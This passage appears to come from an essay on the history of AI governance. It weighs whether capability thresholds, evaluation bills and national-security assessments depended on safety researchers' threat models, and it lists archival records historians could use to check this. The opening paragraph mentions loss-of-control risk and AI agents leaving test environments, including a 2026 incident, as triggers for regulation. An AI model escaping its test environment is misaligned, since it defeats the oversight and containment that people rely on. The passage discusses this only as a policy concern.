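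Of the invented numbers, 30% a year may be a fair guess for weapons and hacking, and 5% for automated research. It is harder to choose a number for loss of control, because incidents could have spurred officials to act. The break-in at Hugging Face and similar cases in 2026 would have alarmed regulators who had never read any safety research. But they would probably have responded with an observed-hazard trigger, such as a duty to report when an AI agent leaves its test environment and to stop similar work until someone finds the cause. This rule would be reasonable, though it would come too late if the first serious incident was irreversible.

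Proposals from late 2026 lean toward letting the government decide. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three federal bills that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. An earlier bill would have made the Energy secretary responsible for a permanent evaluation framework, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so this bill is the nearest Congress has come to the national-security route. All four bills would still depend on the kind of capability tests that safety researchers developed.

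### Records that could settle the premises

Historians could test the first premise with the companies' internal drafts from 2023. If the drafters began with an attack and worked back to a capability, the threshold depended on a threat model. If they chose a capability that sounded alarming and added the reasoning afterwards, a regulator could have done the same without a threat model. Karnofsky observed that the companies published their first thresholds without explaining them, which is consistent with either possibility.

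The most useful records for checking the second premise are the contracts and test reports from before GPT-4's release and from Anthropic's early biological testing. They would show whether company staff or hired biosecurity specialists first described the scenario of a novice with an AI adviser. Interviews with the specialists would also help, because most published accounts come from people in AI.

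Anyone can now check part of the third premise by using NIST's published drafts from March and August 2022, and the comments it received, to trace when the advice to stop for catastrophic risks appeared and who had asked for it. The Commission's internal papers from 2020 and 2021 would show whether officials considered and rejected a rule for general-purpose models or never thought of one.

The fourth premise depends on what security agencies wrote about language models before September 2023. An early assessment would be much stronger evidence if its writers had no contact with safety researchers, so a historian would need to know whom they had consulted as well as when they wrote it. The United States normally keeps many classified records closed for 25 years, and can keep weapons information closed for longer, so a file from 2022 might not become public until the late 2040s. Congressional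 committees with the right clearances could ask for such files sooner.

Interviews with officials on the British taskforce's board could supply some of the missing evidence, particularly if they still have plans or memos from before Hogarth's appointment. Their memories alone would be weaker evidence, because officials may believe they would have seen the danger without the researchers. Researchers may have the opposite bias and believe that nobody else would have seen it.
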